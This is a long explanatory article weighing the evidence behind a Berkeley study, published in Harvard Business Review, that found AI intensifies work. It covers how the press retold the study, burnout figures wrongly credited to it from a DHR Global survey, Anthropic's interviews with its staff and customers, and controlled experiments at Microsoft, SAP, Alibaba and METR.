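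Employees' enjoyment also doesn't show whether the company gained. Prototypes that nobody uses are worth little to an employer and still take up engineers' time, even if people make them willingly. Ranganathan and Ye have not published an estimate of what the additional work was worth. They also haven't described what happened to employees who tried to give up their extra tasks, which would be a good test of how voluntary those tasks still were.

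## How news media reported the finding

*Harvard Business Review* published the article on 9 February 2026, and programmers were among the first to discuss it. Willison blogged about it the same day because he recognised the effect from his own work, which AI had made more productive and more exhausting. He thought the tools had "disrupted decades of existing intuition about sustainable working practices" and that people would need time and discipline to find a new balance.

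Someone shared Willison's post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it had 140 points after about six hours. Readers disagreed about who was to blame. One thought managers should be realistic and not push people too far. Another blamed the workers and quoted the researchers' statement that the company did not require anyone to use AI. Ye's account partly supports both readers, since employees chose their first extra tasks and then found that more was expected of them.

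The business and technology press followed on 10 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez covered the study for Fortune, and Small (2026) summarised it for Entrepreneur in *New Alarming Study Reveals AI Is Making Us Work More, Not Less*. Tech Brew, FlowingData and TechCrunch also wrote about it that day. ACS reported the finding in Australia, ITPro in Britain, heise in Germany and the recruitment site Isarta in Canada. The South Korean news site DigitalToday relayed TechCrunch's report.

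Most of these writers relied on the same magazine article, and few seem to have done much reporting of their own. Quiroz-Gutierrez did interview a social worker and a workplace adviser, but neither had taken part in the research. The articles all reported the same study, so they are not independent evidence for its finding.

### A caution to managers or a verdict on AI

Quiroz-Gutierrez was among the more careful reporters. He wrote that AI was making workers more productive but "could also be burning them out", and he ended with advice for company leaders. Tech Brew treated the finding as the latest case of an old pattern. Its writer noted that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal and that factory owners with power looms had set weavers higher quotas, and doubted that companies would slow down voluntarily.

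Others were harsher. Small wrote that the result had "disastrous implications". Gizmodo described the research as a case study but compared the workplace to "hell on earth", and joked that a founder hoping to become a billionaire would probably love the sound of it.

Gizmodo also questioned whether the employees were getting more done or only felt that they were. It quoted an anonymous worker at the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, who doubted that generative AI was productive once people had proofread and corrected its output. In Ye's account, by contrast, AI did speed up individual tasks, and people filled the saved time with new ones. If the CrowdStrike worker is right, there may be no saved time to fill, and people are busier because the tools create work. An employer would need better tools or less AI to solve that problem, but could solve the one Ye describes only by limiting what people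 take on.

ACS also blurred the distinction between whether AI helps and what people do when it does, which is the Berkeley study's subject. It reported that the Berkeley results corroborated similar studies, and cited a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday in which only 14 percent said they consistently got clear, positive net results from AI. The survey and the study overlap mainly in the case of the engineers who reviewed colleagues' AI-assisted code.

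Some people doubted that AI was the cause. In *UC Berkeley Study*, an undated forum thread among people who described themselves as software engineers and managers, one contributor argued that a company of 200 was almost certainly going through big changes anyway. The contributor had managed teams through two earlier changes of technology, including a move to cloud computing, and remembered that people felt overwhelmed at first and then settled down. Another replied that cloud computing had changed what engineers build, whereas AI changes how fast others expect them to build it, so the pressure might never level off. Figures on the growth of the company in the Berkeley study would help to test the first argument, but nobody has published any. Finding out whether the pressure levels off would take several more years of observation.

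The study also reached readers through the Wall Street Journal, which quoted Ranganathan in an article about ActivTrak's activity data. In *Why Hasn’t AI Made Work Easier?*, Newport, who writes about technology and concentration, discussed her remark that AI makes extra tasks "feel easy and accessible" and compared this with the arrival of email. Sending an email took less effort than sending a fax, so people sent far more messages and spent their days replying.

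A software developer who commented on Newport's post disagreed. Tasks that used to take him a week now took an hour, and he felt he could work less and still achieve as much. Yet he worked roughly the same hours because his employer expected it, and managing several agents at once added some stress. His experience contradicts Ye's less than he seems to have thought, because the easier work had not given him any free time.

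### Changes to the details

Several writers got the size of the study wrong. Small wrote that researchers "tracked 200 employees", and Willison also called it a study of 200 employees. The company had 200 employees in total, but Ye told Counts about "more than 40" interviews. "Tracked" also suggests that Ye recorded the same information about every employee, as in a survey or medical trial, so readers may expect percentages that the researchers have never published.

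The Interview Guys' *AI Burnout Is Real*, a post on a careers blog, has a section headed "The Harvard Study That Changed the Conversation", although its first sentence correctly places the researchers at Berkeley. The study appeared in *Harvard Business Review*, a management magazine that Harvard owns and that publishes work by academics from many universities. The magazine is not peer-reviewed, so it can publish research that is still in progress, as it did here.

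Some descriptions overstated the study's strength. *What the Data Shows*, a chapter of the online book *You on AI*, calls it the "most rigorous empirical study" so far of AI's effect on work. Ethnography can be rigorous, but Dillon and colleagues' randomised experiment is much better able to show what AI caused. The chapter also dates the start of the fieldwork to summer 2025, whereas Willison gives April.

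The most consequential change was to report burnout as an outcome, when Ranganathan and Ye had warned only that it could follow from the habits they saw. Small wrote that fatigue and burnout "offset any productivity gains". Showing this would require measuring both the gains and the losses and comparing them, and the researchers have published neither measurement. DigitalToday similarly reported that adopting AI "accelerates burnout".

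DigitalToday's version also appears to contain errors introduced as the story was retold. It quotes an engineer as saying that AI "ultimately made me work longer". This is probably the employee Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, who said that people work "the same amount or even more", and the wording may have changed in translation. DigitalToday then describes research from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation that circulates economists' working papers, as a study of thousands of workplaces in the United States. The findings it lists, a 3 percent saving in time and no meaningful effect on pay or hours in any occupation, match Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, which the bureau circulated, so the workplaces were almost certainly in Denmark.

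### The burnout rates that came from another survey

Several web pages say the Berkeley study found burnout rates of 62 percent for associates, 61 percent for entry-level staff and 38 percent for top executives. Some add that 83 percent of workers said AI had increased their workload. All four numbers come from the *Workforce Trends Report 2026* (2025) by DHR Global, an executive search firm that also sells leadership advice. The report has no connection to the study. DHR Global released the results on 18 November 2025, nearly twelve weeks before the Berkeley article appeared and while Ye was still doing fieldwork.

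The firm surveyed 1,500 white-collar workers with desk jobs, all at least 21 and proficient in English. A third worked in the United States or Canada, a third in Germany or Britain, and a third in India, Hong Kong or Singapore.

In that survey, 83 percent of respondents felt "at least some degree of burnout", compared with 82 percent the year before. Those figures would include people who felt only slightly burned out. The causes respondents cited most often were an overwhelming workload (48 percent) and long hours (40 percent). AI was not among the five leading causes listed in DHR Global's report, which contains no figure for how many people thought AI had increased their workload.

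The other three numbers are the shares of respondents who said that burnout decreased their engagement with their work, not burnout rates. They were 62 percent of associates, 61 percent of entry-level employees and 38 percent of top executives. DHR Global asked whether various things, including burnout, remote work, job insecurity and generative AI, increased people's engagement, decreased it or had no impact. The firm published these answer options but not the full question.

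DHR Global's *Workforce Trends Report 2025* (2024), the previous edition, defined engagement as feeling enthusiastic about one's work or emotionally invested in its goals. If two associates were equally burned out, but one had stopped caring about the job and the other still loved it, only the first would count towards the 62 percent. Across the whole sample, 52 percent said burnout lowered their engagement and 26 percent said it raised it. The second answer would make no sense if the question had been whether they were burned out.

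According to Fortune (2025), 67 percent of respondents to the previous year's survey said that a tight job market increased their engagement. Readers are unlikely to conclude from this that 67 percent of workers were in a tight job market. They could more easily make the equivalent mistake with the burnout figures, because it sounds plausible that 62 percent of workers were burned out.

DHR Global's wording may have contributed. It introduced the figures with the sentence "Burnout also hits some employee groups harder than others", which sounds like the start of a list of burnout rates. The firm did publish burnout rates by industry, but not by seniority. Two of the industry rates happen to be 62 and 61 percent as well, for moderate to extreme burnout in retail and healthcare. Hunt Scanlon's *Workforce Trends 2026*, an article in the recruitment trade press, still explained correctly that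 the seniority figures were about reduced engagement.

It is unclear who first attributed the numbers to the Berkeley study. The opening post of the forum thread misattributes only some of them. It gives 62, 61 and 38 percent as burnout rates that the Berkeley researchers found "by month six", but later correctly credits the 83 percent to DHR Global. Most likely, somebody cited the survey next to the study as background, and later writers lost track of which numbers came from which source. The thread is undated, though, so the other versions may not have come from it.

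*Berkeley Study Finds AI Increases Employee Workload Instead of Reducing It*, a short blog post from March 2026, attributes all four numbers to the Berkeley study and changes what the 83 percent refers to. It lists only *Harvard Business Review* as a source. The Interview Guys made the same substitution and also said that AI caused the burnout.

| Figure | DHR Global's survey | Forum thread | March blog post | Careers blog |
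|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | Associates whose engagement fell because of burnout | Associates with burnout | Mid-level staff with burnout | Associates with burnout from AI |
| 61% | Entry-level employees whose engagement fell because of burnout | Entry-level workers with burnout | Entry-level staff with burnout | Entry-level workers with burnout from AI |
| 38% | Top executives whose engagement fell because of burnout | Top executives with burnout | Managers with burnout | Top executives with burnout from AI |
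| 83% | Workers with at least some burnout | Workers with burnout, credited to DHR Global | Employees whose workload rose because of AI | Workers whose workload rose because of AI |

The March post is wrong even as an account of the DHR survey, in which the figure for managers was 48 percent.

Readers had reasons to doubt the numbers even without knowing their source. No report mentions top executives as a separate group among the people Ye interviewed. A company of 200 might have six top executives, and no whole number of people out of six comes to 38 percent.

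The error matters because people based arguments on it. One contributor to the forum thread called the gap between 62 and 38 percent the "most damning number in this study" and took it as proof that the people who make decisions about AI do not bear its burdens. The Interview Guys explained the gap by saying that junior workers clean up AI drafts while executives set strategy, and advised job seekers accordingly. These figures can't show that junior staff carry more of the burden, though they may well do so. DHR Global did find a gap in enthusiasm for AI, with 74 percent of top executives and 27 percent of entry-level employees saying that generative AI raised their engagement. In the sample as a whole, 55 percent said AI raised their engagement and 13 percent said it lowered it.

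### Back in the news in November

On 4 November 2026, nine months after the article appeared, Tech Times UK reported an ActivTrak analysis in which AI users had workday spans up to 90 minutes longer than those of non-users. It cited the Berkeley findings as a possible explanation. Ye's account could explain the longer days, but the connection is only suggestive because the two studies cover different people in different years.

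Four days later, Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, called the same spans an "active workday". A span runs from the first recorded activity to the last, so someone who takes a long lunch and answers one email at seven in the evening has a long span without having worked throughout. Wilkins also wrote of workers who had been forced to adopt AI, and suggested that either correcting poor AI output takes longer than doing the job by hand or employers use AI as an excuse to demand more. Neither explanation matches Ye's account, in which AI use was optional and people lengthened their own days. Workday spans alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

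## What interviews at other companies found

The Berkeley fieldwork covered one company, but interviews elsewhere can show whether other workers describe the same changes. Much of the interview evidence comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which has questioned its own staff and its customers.

In August 2025, midway through Ye's fieldwork, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Just over half answered a notice on internal message channels, and the company recruited the rest by contacting 207 people directly. It then interviewed the first 53 who responded. It also analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions.

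For *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, Anthropic conducted anonymous, face-to-face interviews with people at 58 American companies that pay for Claude. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, the companies included start-ups built around AI, century-old firms, manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers. Anthropic chose them for their range, so its percentages describe this group and not American business as a whole. The researchers did 66 interviews, usually one per company, so they could seldom compare a manager's account with that of the people who did the work. Ye, by contrast, spoke to more than 40 people at a single company.

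### Wider jobs

Like the employees Ye interviewed, Anthropic's engineers described taking on a wider range of work. Some who normally worked on back-end code began building user interfaces. One produced an interface that surprised the company's designers, and had to explain that Claude had made it. Researchers made their own interactive charts, and staff with no technical training fixed errors in code.

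Unlike the Berkeley study, the survey also includes an estimate of how much AI-assisted work was new. Employees estimated that they would never have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, including nice-to-have dashboards, tedious documentation and experiments that would have cost too much to run by hand. They said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work. If both percentages refer to working time, new tasks took up about 16 percent of their time (0.59 × 0.27), or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

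Those six hours could have lengthened the working week or filled time that Claude had freed. Anthropic couldn't tell which, because it had not asked in enough detail how people spent the time they saved. For most kinds of task, employees reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more. The estimates also depend on employees judging what they would have done without Claude, which is hard to do accurately.

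One employee gave an explanation much like Ye's, saying that Claude had reduced the energy needed to start on a problem, so "I'm willing to tackle so many additional things". Others ran several copies of Claude at once, as employees in the Berkeley study did with background agents.

The customer interviews suggest that jobs can widen outside technology companies too. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes a former airport operations manager who built software to track vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, wrote a program to monitor filtration rates and learned from Claude that the language was called Python. The researchers could classify about 100 pieces of software that people had built with AI. Four-fifths of them automated tasks people had been doing by hand, Faisal reports, so much of this new programming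 was meant to remove other work.

Some people who could have taken on a new task chose not to. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI, but dropped the plan after comparing its cost with that of existing software, which was $30 to $100 a month. The firm would have saved the subscription fee but would have needed someone to maintain the dashboard, and its recruiters were not software engineers.

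A job can also change without growing. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every building site each morning and turn the answers into daily reports for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the manager talks to clients about more important problems. That may be harder work, but it replaced the old task rather than adding to it.

### More output to read and check

Some of the extra work fell on people who had not produced anything with AI. Interviewees at one customer company spoke of "Claude grenades", long AI-generated messages that heavy users sent to colleagues, who had to decipher them. One employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. The IT staff were in a similar position to the engineers in the Berkeley study, who had to review code that colleagues had made with AI.

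People also have to check the AI output they requested themselves. At Anthropic, more than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude. Some said they spent much more time on certain tasks when they used it, usually because they had to clean up its code or understand a program they had not written.

Researchers with no stake in Claude have found similar checking work. In *The Illusion of Relief*, Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) analysed questionnaires, including written answers to open questions, from 44 software practitioners at nine organisations. The practitioners said that AI saved them time, but that they spent effort giving it background information, writing prompts, and reviewing, correcting and integrating the results. They expected to write less code in future and spend more time guiding and evaluating AI. These changes are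 within software jobs, whereas Ye saw work spread into other people's jobs. Dasanayake and colleagues could not determine whether the practitioners' overall mental workload had gone up or down.

The same problem may arise well beyond software. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, concludes from a review of earlier research, not from the businesses themselves, that verification often limits what workers can do with AI more than generation does. Workers have to decide whether an answer is good enough to use and when to look elsewhere.

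In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), a field study of the programming assistant Copilot, developers rated their workload lower when they used only its chat window or only its in-code suggestions than when they used neither. When they used both, they rated it higher than with suggestions alone and not clearly different from working without AI. The researchers thought that switching between the two might have taken effort. Their results suggest that juggling may contribute more to the strain Ye describes than AI use itself.

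Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many turned to building tools to keep track of agents and monitoring what they do, which the researchers call "meta-work". Staff spent about 22 percent of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

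Wilmers and colleagues combined 17 interviews with company records, so some of these figures do not depend on employees' memories. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year before. But the company tripled in size over roughly the same period, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report. Fast-growing companies tend to need more meetings with or without AI, so the increase may not be due to AI.

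It is also unclear how much of the supervision was necessary. Agents spent more time waiting for people than working, but Hochstein (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the researchers never discuss whether this matters to the business. If an idle agent costs the company little, employees could let it wait while they finish a meal or a conversation, and some of the pressure to keep every agent busy may come from habit.

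### Who asked for the extra work

At the company in the Berkeley study, employees mostly began the extra tasks themselves. Some of Anthropic's customers more deliberately redesigned jobs around AI. One merged the work of product managers, designers, developers and testers into a single job, so that one person could take a product from idea to release. Another combined finding new customers, selling to large accounts and looking after existing clients. The researchers concluded that the most valuable uses of AI often involved this kind of reorganisation.

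An employee in a merged job has a wider range of tasks because a manager decided she should. This is task expansion but not workload creep, which nobody decides on. It may be easier to manage than creep, since a manager who adds testing to a designer's job can see that she will need time for it. But the manager can underestimate that time, and the designer may find a written job description harder to refuse than a colleague's example.

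Managers can also add to people's work by not hiring. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Most of these reductions were at companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from leaving jobs unfilled when people resigned. Six start-ups estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many employees.

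These figures show that the companies planned to do more work per employee, but they don't measure whether each employee worked harder. If AI does all of a departed colleague's tasks, the remaining staff may notice no difference, but if it does 80 percent of them, someone has to do the other 20 percent and check the AI's work. An executive who reports that his company managed without a replacement may not know how much of the work his staff absorbed, as employees did at the company in the Berkeley study.

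One customer introduced an AI tool for checking documents and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent, Neely reports. Managers hoped that existing reviewers would check twice as many documents, but found it hard to persuade them, according to 虎嗅网. Some reviewers could now finish a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. The managers considered offering gift cards to get reviewers to work faster.

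The reviewers had good reason not to show how fast they could work. Suppose they normally handled six documents an hour, at ten minutes each, and managers doubled the quota to twelve. A reviewer who needed two minutes per document could meet the new quota in 24 minutes. If her manager found out, the next quota might be 30 an hour.

Anthropic employees said in 2025 that they wanted to do many of their new tasks, but some later told the researchers they felt constant pressure to move as fast as possible and to use Claude for everything, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告* (2026), another Chinese news report. This change is consistent with the rising expectations Ye describes. But the researchers may have spoken to different employees in 2025 and 2026, and the company's rapid growth could also have created pressure.

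### Whether workers minded

Anthropic's engineers disagreed about whether their work had improved. Many liked being able to try more ideas and avoid dull tasks, and on average they said they would not have enjoyed doing 44 percent of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Others missed programming. "Spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling," one said. Some worried that they were losing the skills they needed to check Claude's code, and several regretted that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions.

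These complaints are mostly about the kind of work people did. The employees in the Berkeley study also complained about the amount, saying they felt stretched and their breaks no longer refreshed them. Anthropic's interviewers asked mainly about delegation, skills, colleagues and careers, so they may have missed tiredness that Ye's question about the end of the day would have revealed.

Customers' reactions seem to have depended on who kept the time that AI saved. An employee at a building materials company said that a series of small automations had changed their life. Staff at a food company thanked an executive because they could finally take a holiday without worrying. These people had less to do, or at least less to worry about. Most of the employees in the Berkeley study had expected the same result but did not get it.

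Some workers kept the time AI saved them by hiding it. One executive discovered that employees would not say how much time they saved because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some people at companies he had invested in were working only half the day. Their behaviour is almost the reverse of what Ye saw, but it fits her explanation that expectations rise when colleagues and managers see extra output. Workers who hide the time they save avoid those higher expectations.

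Of the uses of AI for which interviewees described a benefit, 55 percent increased the company's output and 19 percent cut its costs, while 7 percent directly benefited employees, mostly by removing tedious tasks. Only 1 percent of these uses gave anyone more time off. The executives interviewed couldn't report free time they didn't know about, so the true share is probably higher, but nobody can tell from these interviews how much higher.

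### Anthropic's interest and the bias the studies share

Anthropic earns money when companies use Claude, so it benefits if readers believe that AI makes people productive without putting many of them out of work. It also chose whom to interview, and its employees knew that their answers were not anonymous. Neely calls a vendor's interviews with its own customers "a signal rather than a census". When Anthropic published its October 2026 staff study, outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind it and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny. The Guardian also noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November.

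Some of the results are unflattering to Anthropic, such as the Claude grenades, the employees who lost time cleaning up code, and the tiny share of uses that gave anyone more rest. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left them out. The finding that human attention limits what agents can do is more ambiguous, because it describes a burden on employees but also implies that the product works faster than people can keep up with, which would appeal to investors.

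Agreement between the studies makes it less likely that the company in the Berkeley study was unusual. In August 2025, six months before Ranganathan and Ye published, Anthropic's engineers said that their jobs had broadened and that tasks had become easier to start, so they can't have picked up the idea from news reports about the study. The customer interviews cover occupations that Ye never observed. But people interviewed in 2026 may have read that AI intensifies work and described their own experience in those terms.

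The agreement is much weaker evidence about how common intensification is, because the studies share several biases. Nearly all the participants worked at companies that had adopted AI, and many had chosen to take part. The studies were unlikely to include people who had tried a chatbot and given it up, or people whose employers had dismissed them. According to 虎嗅网, five of Anthropic's customers had dismissed employees who firmly resisted AI, and interviews with those employees might have given a different picture of whether workers minded.

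Memory can create the same error in every study. A product manager is likely to remember the first program she wrote, but may forget the weekly report she stopped producing. If most people remember this way, researchers will hear about wider jobs at every company, and more interviews would not correct the imbalance. It would help more to ask people to list the tasks they had dropped and compare their answers with calendars or files from before they used AI.

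## What controlled experiments found about workload

A controlled experiment compares workers who are randomly given an AI tool with workers who aren't, so it doesn't rely on anyone's memory of work before AI. In a large sample, random assignment should make ambition and enthusiasm for AI about equally common in both groups, even if the researchers didn't measure them. A busy season would affect both groups too. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the likely cause.

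Most experiments with generative AI measure how long people take to finish one task, such as writing a short report or program, with or without a chatbot. Researchers can learn from this whether AI saves time, but Ye's claim is about what people do with the time they save. Participants in a laboratory have no backlog of other jobs and no manager who might expect more next month. To measure total workload, researchers have to follow people through their ordinary weeks.

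### Less email and little sign of new work

Dillon and colleagues ran the Copilot experiment from September 2023 to October 2024. Microsoft 365 Copilot adds generative AI to office programs, where it can summarise emails and meetings and draft replies and documents. Each of the 66 firms could buy only 300 licences at the time and agreed to give out at least 50 of them by lottery. The participants were mostly early- or mid-career analysts, project managers and similar staff. Microsoft's software recorded their activity for at least four months beforehand and up to 24 weeks afterwards. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

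The lottery produced similar groups. Before anyone had a licence, the future winners spent 11.6 hours a week on email and the others spent 11.7. The table gives the estimated effects on people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had won a licence. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Per week | Average before | Effect of regular use | Range |
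|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −3.56 | −4.42 to −2.70 |
| Hours on email outside the usual working day | 2.19 | −0.83 | −1.08 to −0.58 |
| Email conversations answered | 13.56 | −0.24 | −0.83 to +0.35 |
| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.19 | −0.03 to +0.41 |
| Hours in Word | 1.63 | +0.24 | −0.17 to +0.65 |
| Documents completed as main editor | 0.76 | +0.07 | −0.03 to +0.16 |

Regular users answered about as many emails as before in much less time. They also spent 50 minutes less on email outside their usual hours, so at least for email, work did not spread into the evening.

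The saving of 3.6 hours depends on how the researchers counted. They treated someone as working on email until 15 minutes passed without the person opening a new message, so someone who opened one every ten minutes could be counted as working on email all morning. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the experiment, counted only the time spent reading messages and found that people who used Copilot saved about half an hour a week. Some of the 3.6 hours was probably other work that people used to do between emails and now did in longer stretches.

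It is also unclear what people did with the time. Regular users gained almost four hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time, which is any stretch of at least half an hour in the working day with no email activity. That could include time spent writing a report or taking a walk. The researchers had no measure of total working hours, so they could not tell whether people rested more or did more of something else.

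Dillon and colleagues found no detectable change in time spent in meetings or in Word, or in the number of documents completed. They concluded that people kept doing the same kind of work and gained no new duties. Ye, by contrast, saw people take on new tasks, such as product managers who began writing code.

### Why Copilot users may not have taken on more

The simplest explanation is that people did take on more, but the researchers could not see it. They had data only from Microsoft's office programs and did not know what anyone was writing about. If an analyst had started programming in other software, they would not have seen that work. Even for documents, which they could count, the range in the table allows for a rise of about a fifth.

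The earlier report did find small increases, with Copilot users creating 11 percent more Word documents, reading 14 percent more of their colleagues' documents and editing 4 percent more files. The later analysis used stricter statistical tests, counted completed documents and included only people who regularly used Word. The only clear increase was in documents that people completed with colleagues, about one extra document every nine months.

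Large-scale task expansion would probably still have led to more messages and meetings. For example, a product manager who writes code usually has to communicate with an engineer who reviews it. The number of email conversations that regular users answered could have risen by at most about 3 percent, and their time in meetings by at most about 8 percent. People could have discussed new work in chat messages or in person, but it seems unlikely that many of their jobs changed substantially.

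The tool is a better explanation. An email summary can help an analyst do her existing job faster, but it doesn't give her the skills for a different one. The product managers at the company in the Berkeley study could take on engineering because AI supplied the programming knowledge they lacked. When an AI tool helps with people's main work, they may produce more of it. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* cites research in which software developers completed 26 percent more tasks with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but those developers did more of their usual work rather than taking on someone else's.

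Many people also used Copilot lightly. At the firm with the lowest use, licensed workers used it in 6 percent of weeks on average, compared with 75 percent at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their earlier work habits did, perhaps because some firms offered training or encouragement.

The experiment ended six months before Ye's fieldwork began, which matters mainly because the tools changed. AI agents became much more widely used in 2025. Time to adjust seems less important. Email time fell in the first month and stayed lower, with no sign that other recorded work gradually grew to replace it. In Ye's account, expectations can rise within months, so half a year should have been long enough to see at least the start of this effect.

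But in her account, expectations rise because colleagues and managers see what people can do with AI, and the typical participant in the experiment had only one close co-worker with a Copilot licence. A manager could hardly make faster work the norm for a whole team when most of the team lacked the tool.

Dillon and colleagues compared people who had a larger share of co-workers with Copilot licenses to people who had a smaller share, and found no significant difference in Copilot's effects. Even in the group with the larger share, only 37 percent of close co-workers had access on average, so the result is weak evidence about a company where everybody does.

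A lottery among individuals can also hide work that people pass on to colleagues. Suppose a Copilot user saves an hour by sending long AI-written messages, and a colleague without a licence spends an extra hour reading them. Together they have saved no time, but a researcher comparing them will find that the Copilot user spends two hours less on email. Licences were too scarce for this to have distorted the results much. The distortion could be large in an experiment at a company like the one Ye studied, where engineers had to review what others made with AI.

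The type of tool and the isolation of its users are therefore the most convincing explanations for the contrast, although the experiment cannot separate their effects. The results are good evidence that giving scattered employees an office assistant does not by itself intensify work, but much weaker evidence about what happens when whole companies use programming agents.

### Effort and divided attention

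Records from office programs show how long people worked but not how hard. Researchers from the University of Potsdam and the software company SAP measured effort directly for *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*. They had 22 SAP employees do twelve short tasks, such as writing or debugging code and summarising an email. After each, participants rated its mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they thought they had done. The researchers averaged the six ratings to measure workload.

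Workload ratings were roughly 45 percent lower than without AI when people used only GitHub Copilot's in-code suggestions, and about a third lower when they used only its chat window. Ratings were not clearly lower when people used both.

Participants chose between suggestions and chat, so this comparison was not randomized. Someone whose first approach fails on a hard task will probably try the other, and may then rate the task as demanding because the task itself was hard. Switching between the two may add effort, as the researchers suggest, but to test this properly they would need to assign each way of using Copilot at random.

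The tasks were also short, averaging less than six minutes without AI. Between the two test sessions, the same people kept notes on three days of normal work. They used AI for 120 of the 445 tasks they recorded, and rated those tasks as more mentally demanding than the others but felt more productive. Ye heard about a similar mix of momentum and strain. However, people may turn to AI when their work is already difficult, and the researchers had encouraged participants to use it for at least an hour a day.

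A randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, provides stronger evidence about divided attention. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied customer service staff who often handle several chats at once. Some staff, chosen by lottery, received an AI assistant that suggests what the customer's problem is and how to solve it. Staff could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, which appeared only at the start of a chat.

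On average, staff who used the assistant finished chats sooner and received better ratings from customers. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so the chats were not solving more problems. A manager who looked only at speed and ratings might raise targets because of a partly superficial improvement.

The staff with the best ratings before the experiment received lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers returned with the same problem. The researchers compared them with equally well-rated colleagues who had no assistant, so the usual tendency of top performers to slip back towards the average cannot explain the result. Top performers who used the assistant spent more time away from each chat in its later stages and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted routines that had worked well.

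This supports part of the Berkeley researchers' warning, that people who divide their attention may do worse work. It is less informative about task expansion, because customer service staff have little freedom to invent new tasks. Speed, ratings and repeat contacts also don't show whether the work left staff more tired.

### When people misjudge the time they save

Workers may also be wrong about how much time AI saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task.

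Tasks took the programmers 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, but they estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20 percent. One possible reason is that AI made the work easier, and they mistook an easier task for a shorter one. That would fit the lower workload ratings at SAP.

An error of this kind could lengthen a working week. Suppose a programmer believes that AI has cut a ten-hour job to eight hours, and promises a colleague two hours of help. If the job actually takes twelve hours, she will work fourteen hours instead of the ten she planned. She may then tell an interviewer that AI saved her time but her workload grew. Ye's account assumes that people really saved time on individual tasks, which nobody has measured at the company she studied.

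AI tools have improved a good deal since that trial. METR (2026) reported results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial now worked an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits an estimated 4 percent faster. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR believes the real gains were larger.

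The reason is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Some programmers declined to join, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks in case they had to do them without AI. They tended to hold back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the trial missed some of AI's largest benefits.

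That reluctance fits the part of Ye's cycle in which people come to rely on AI, although it doesn't show that their workloads had grown. Some programmers also said they attempted different tasks with agents. Others said the quality of the finished work differed, such as in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If they wrote more tests or documentation with AI, some of the time it saved went into doing the same job more thoroughly.

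METR also found it hard to measure time. While an agent worked on one task, its user often started another and then struggled to say how long either had taken. Timing each task separately works poorly for people who have several under way, the habit that interested Ye, so researchers studying workload need to measure the whole day.

### An experiment that would test the Berkeley claim

A direct test would randomly assign AI to whole teams and follow the teams for a year. Each team would include the people who review its work, so that any burden passed from product managers to engineers stays within the group. Everyone on a team would have the same tools, so that new expectations could form. Researchers would measure several things, starting a few months before the teams received AI so that nobody had to rely on memory.

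| Subject | How researchers could record it | What Ye's account predicts for teams with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Activity logs, and short diaries for work away from the computer | Longer days, or the same hours with fewer pauses |
| Range of tasks | Weekly lists of tasks that people started and dropped | More kinds of task, with few dropped |
| Work for colleagues | Counts of reviews, corrections and requests for help | More checking, especially for engineers |
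| Expectations | Managers' targets, deadlines and hiring plans | Higher targets after output rises |
| Strain | Weekly ratings of tiredness, and a burnout questionnaire every six months | Little change at first, then an increase |

The timing of these changes matters as much as the totals. If targets rose before output did, managers would have caused the extra work more directly than Ye suggests. If strain rose in the first month and then faded, people may just have found new software tiring to learn.

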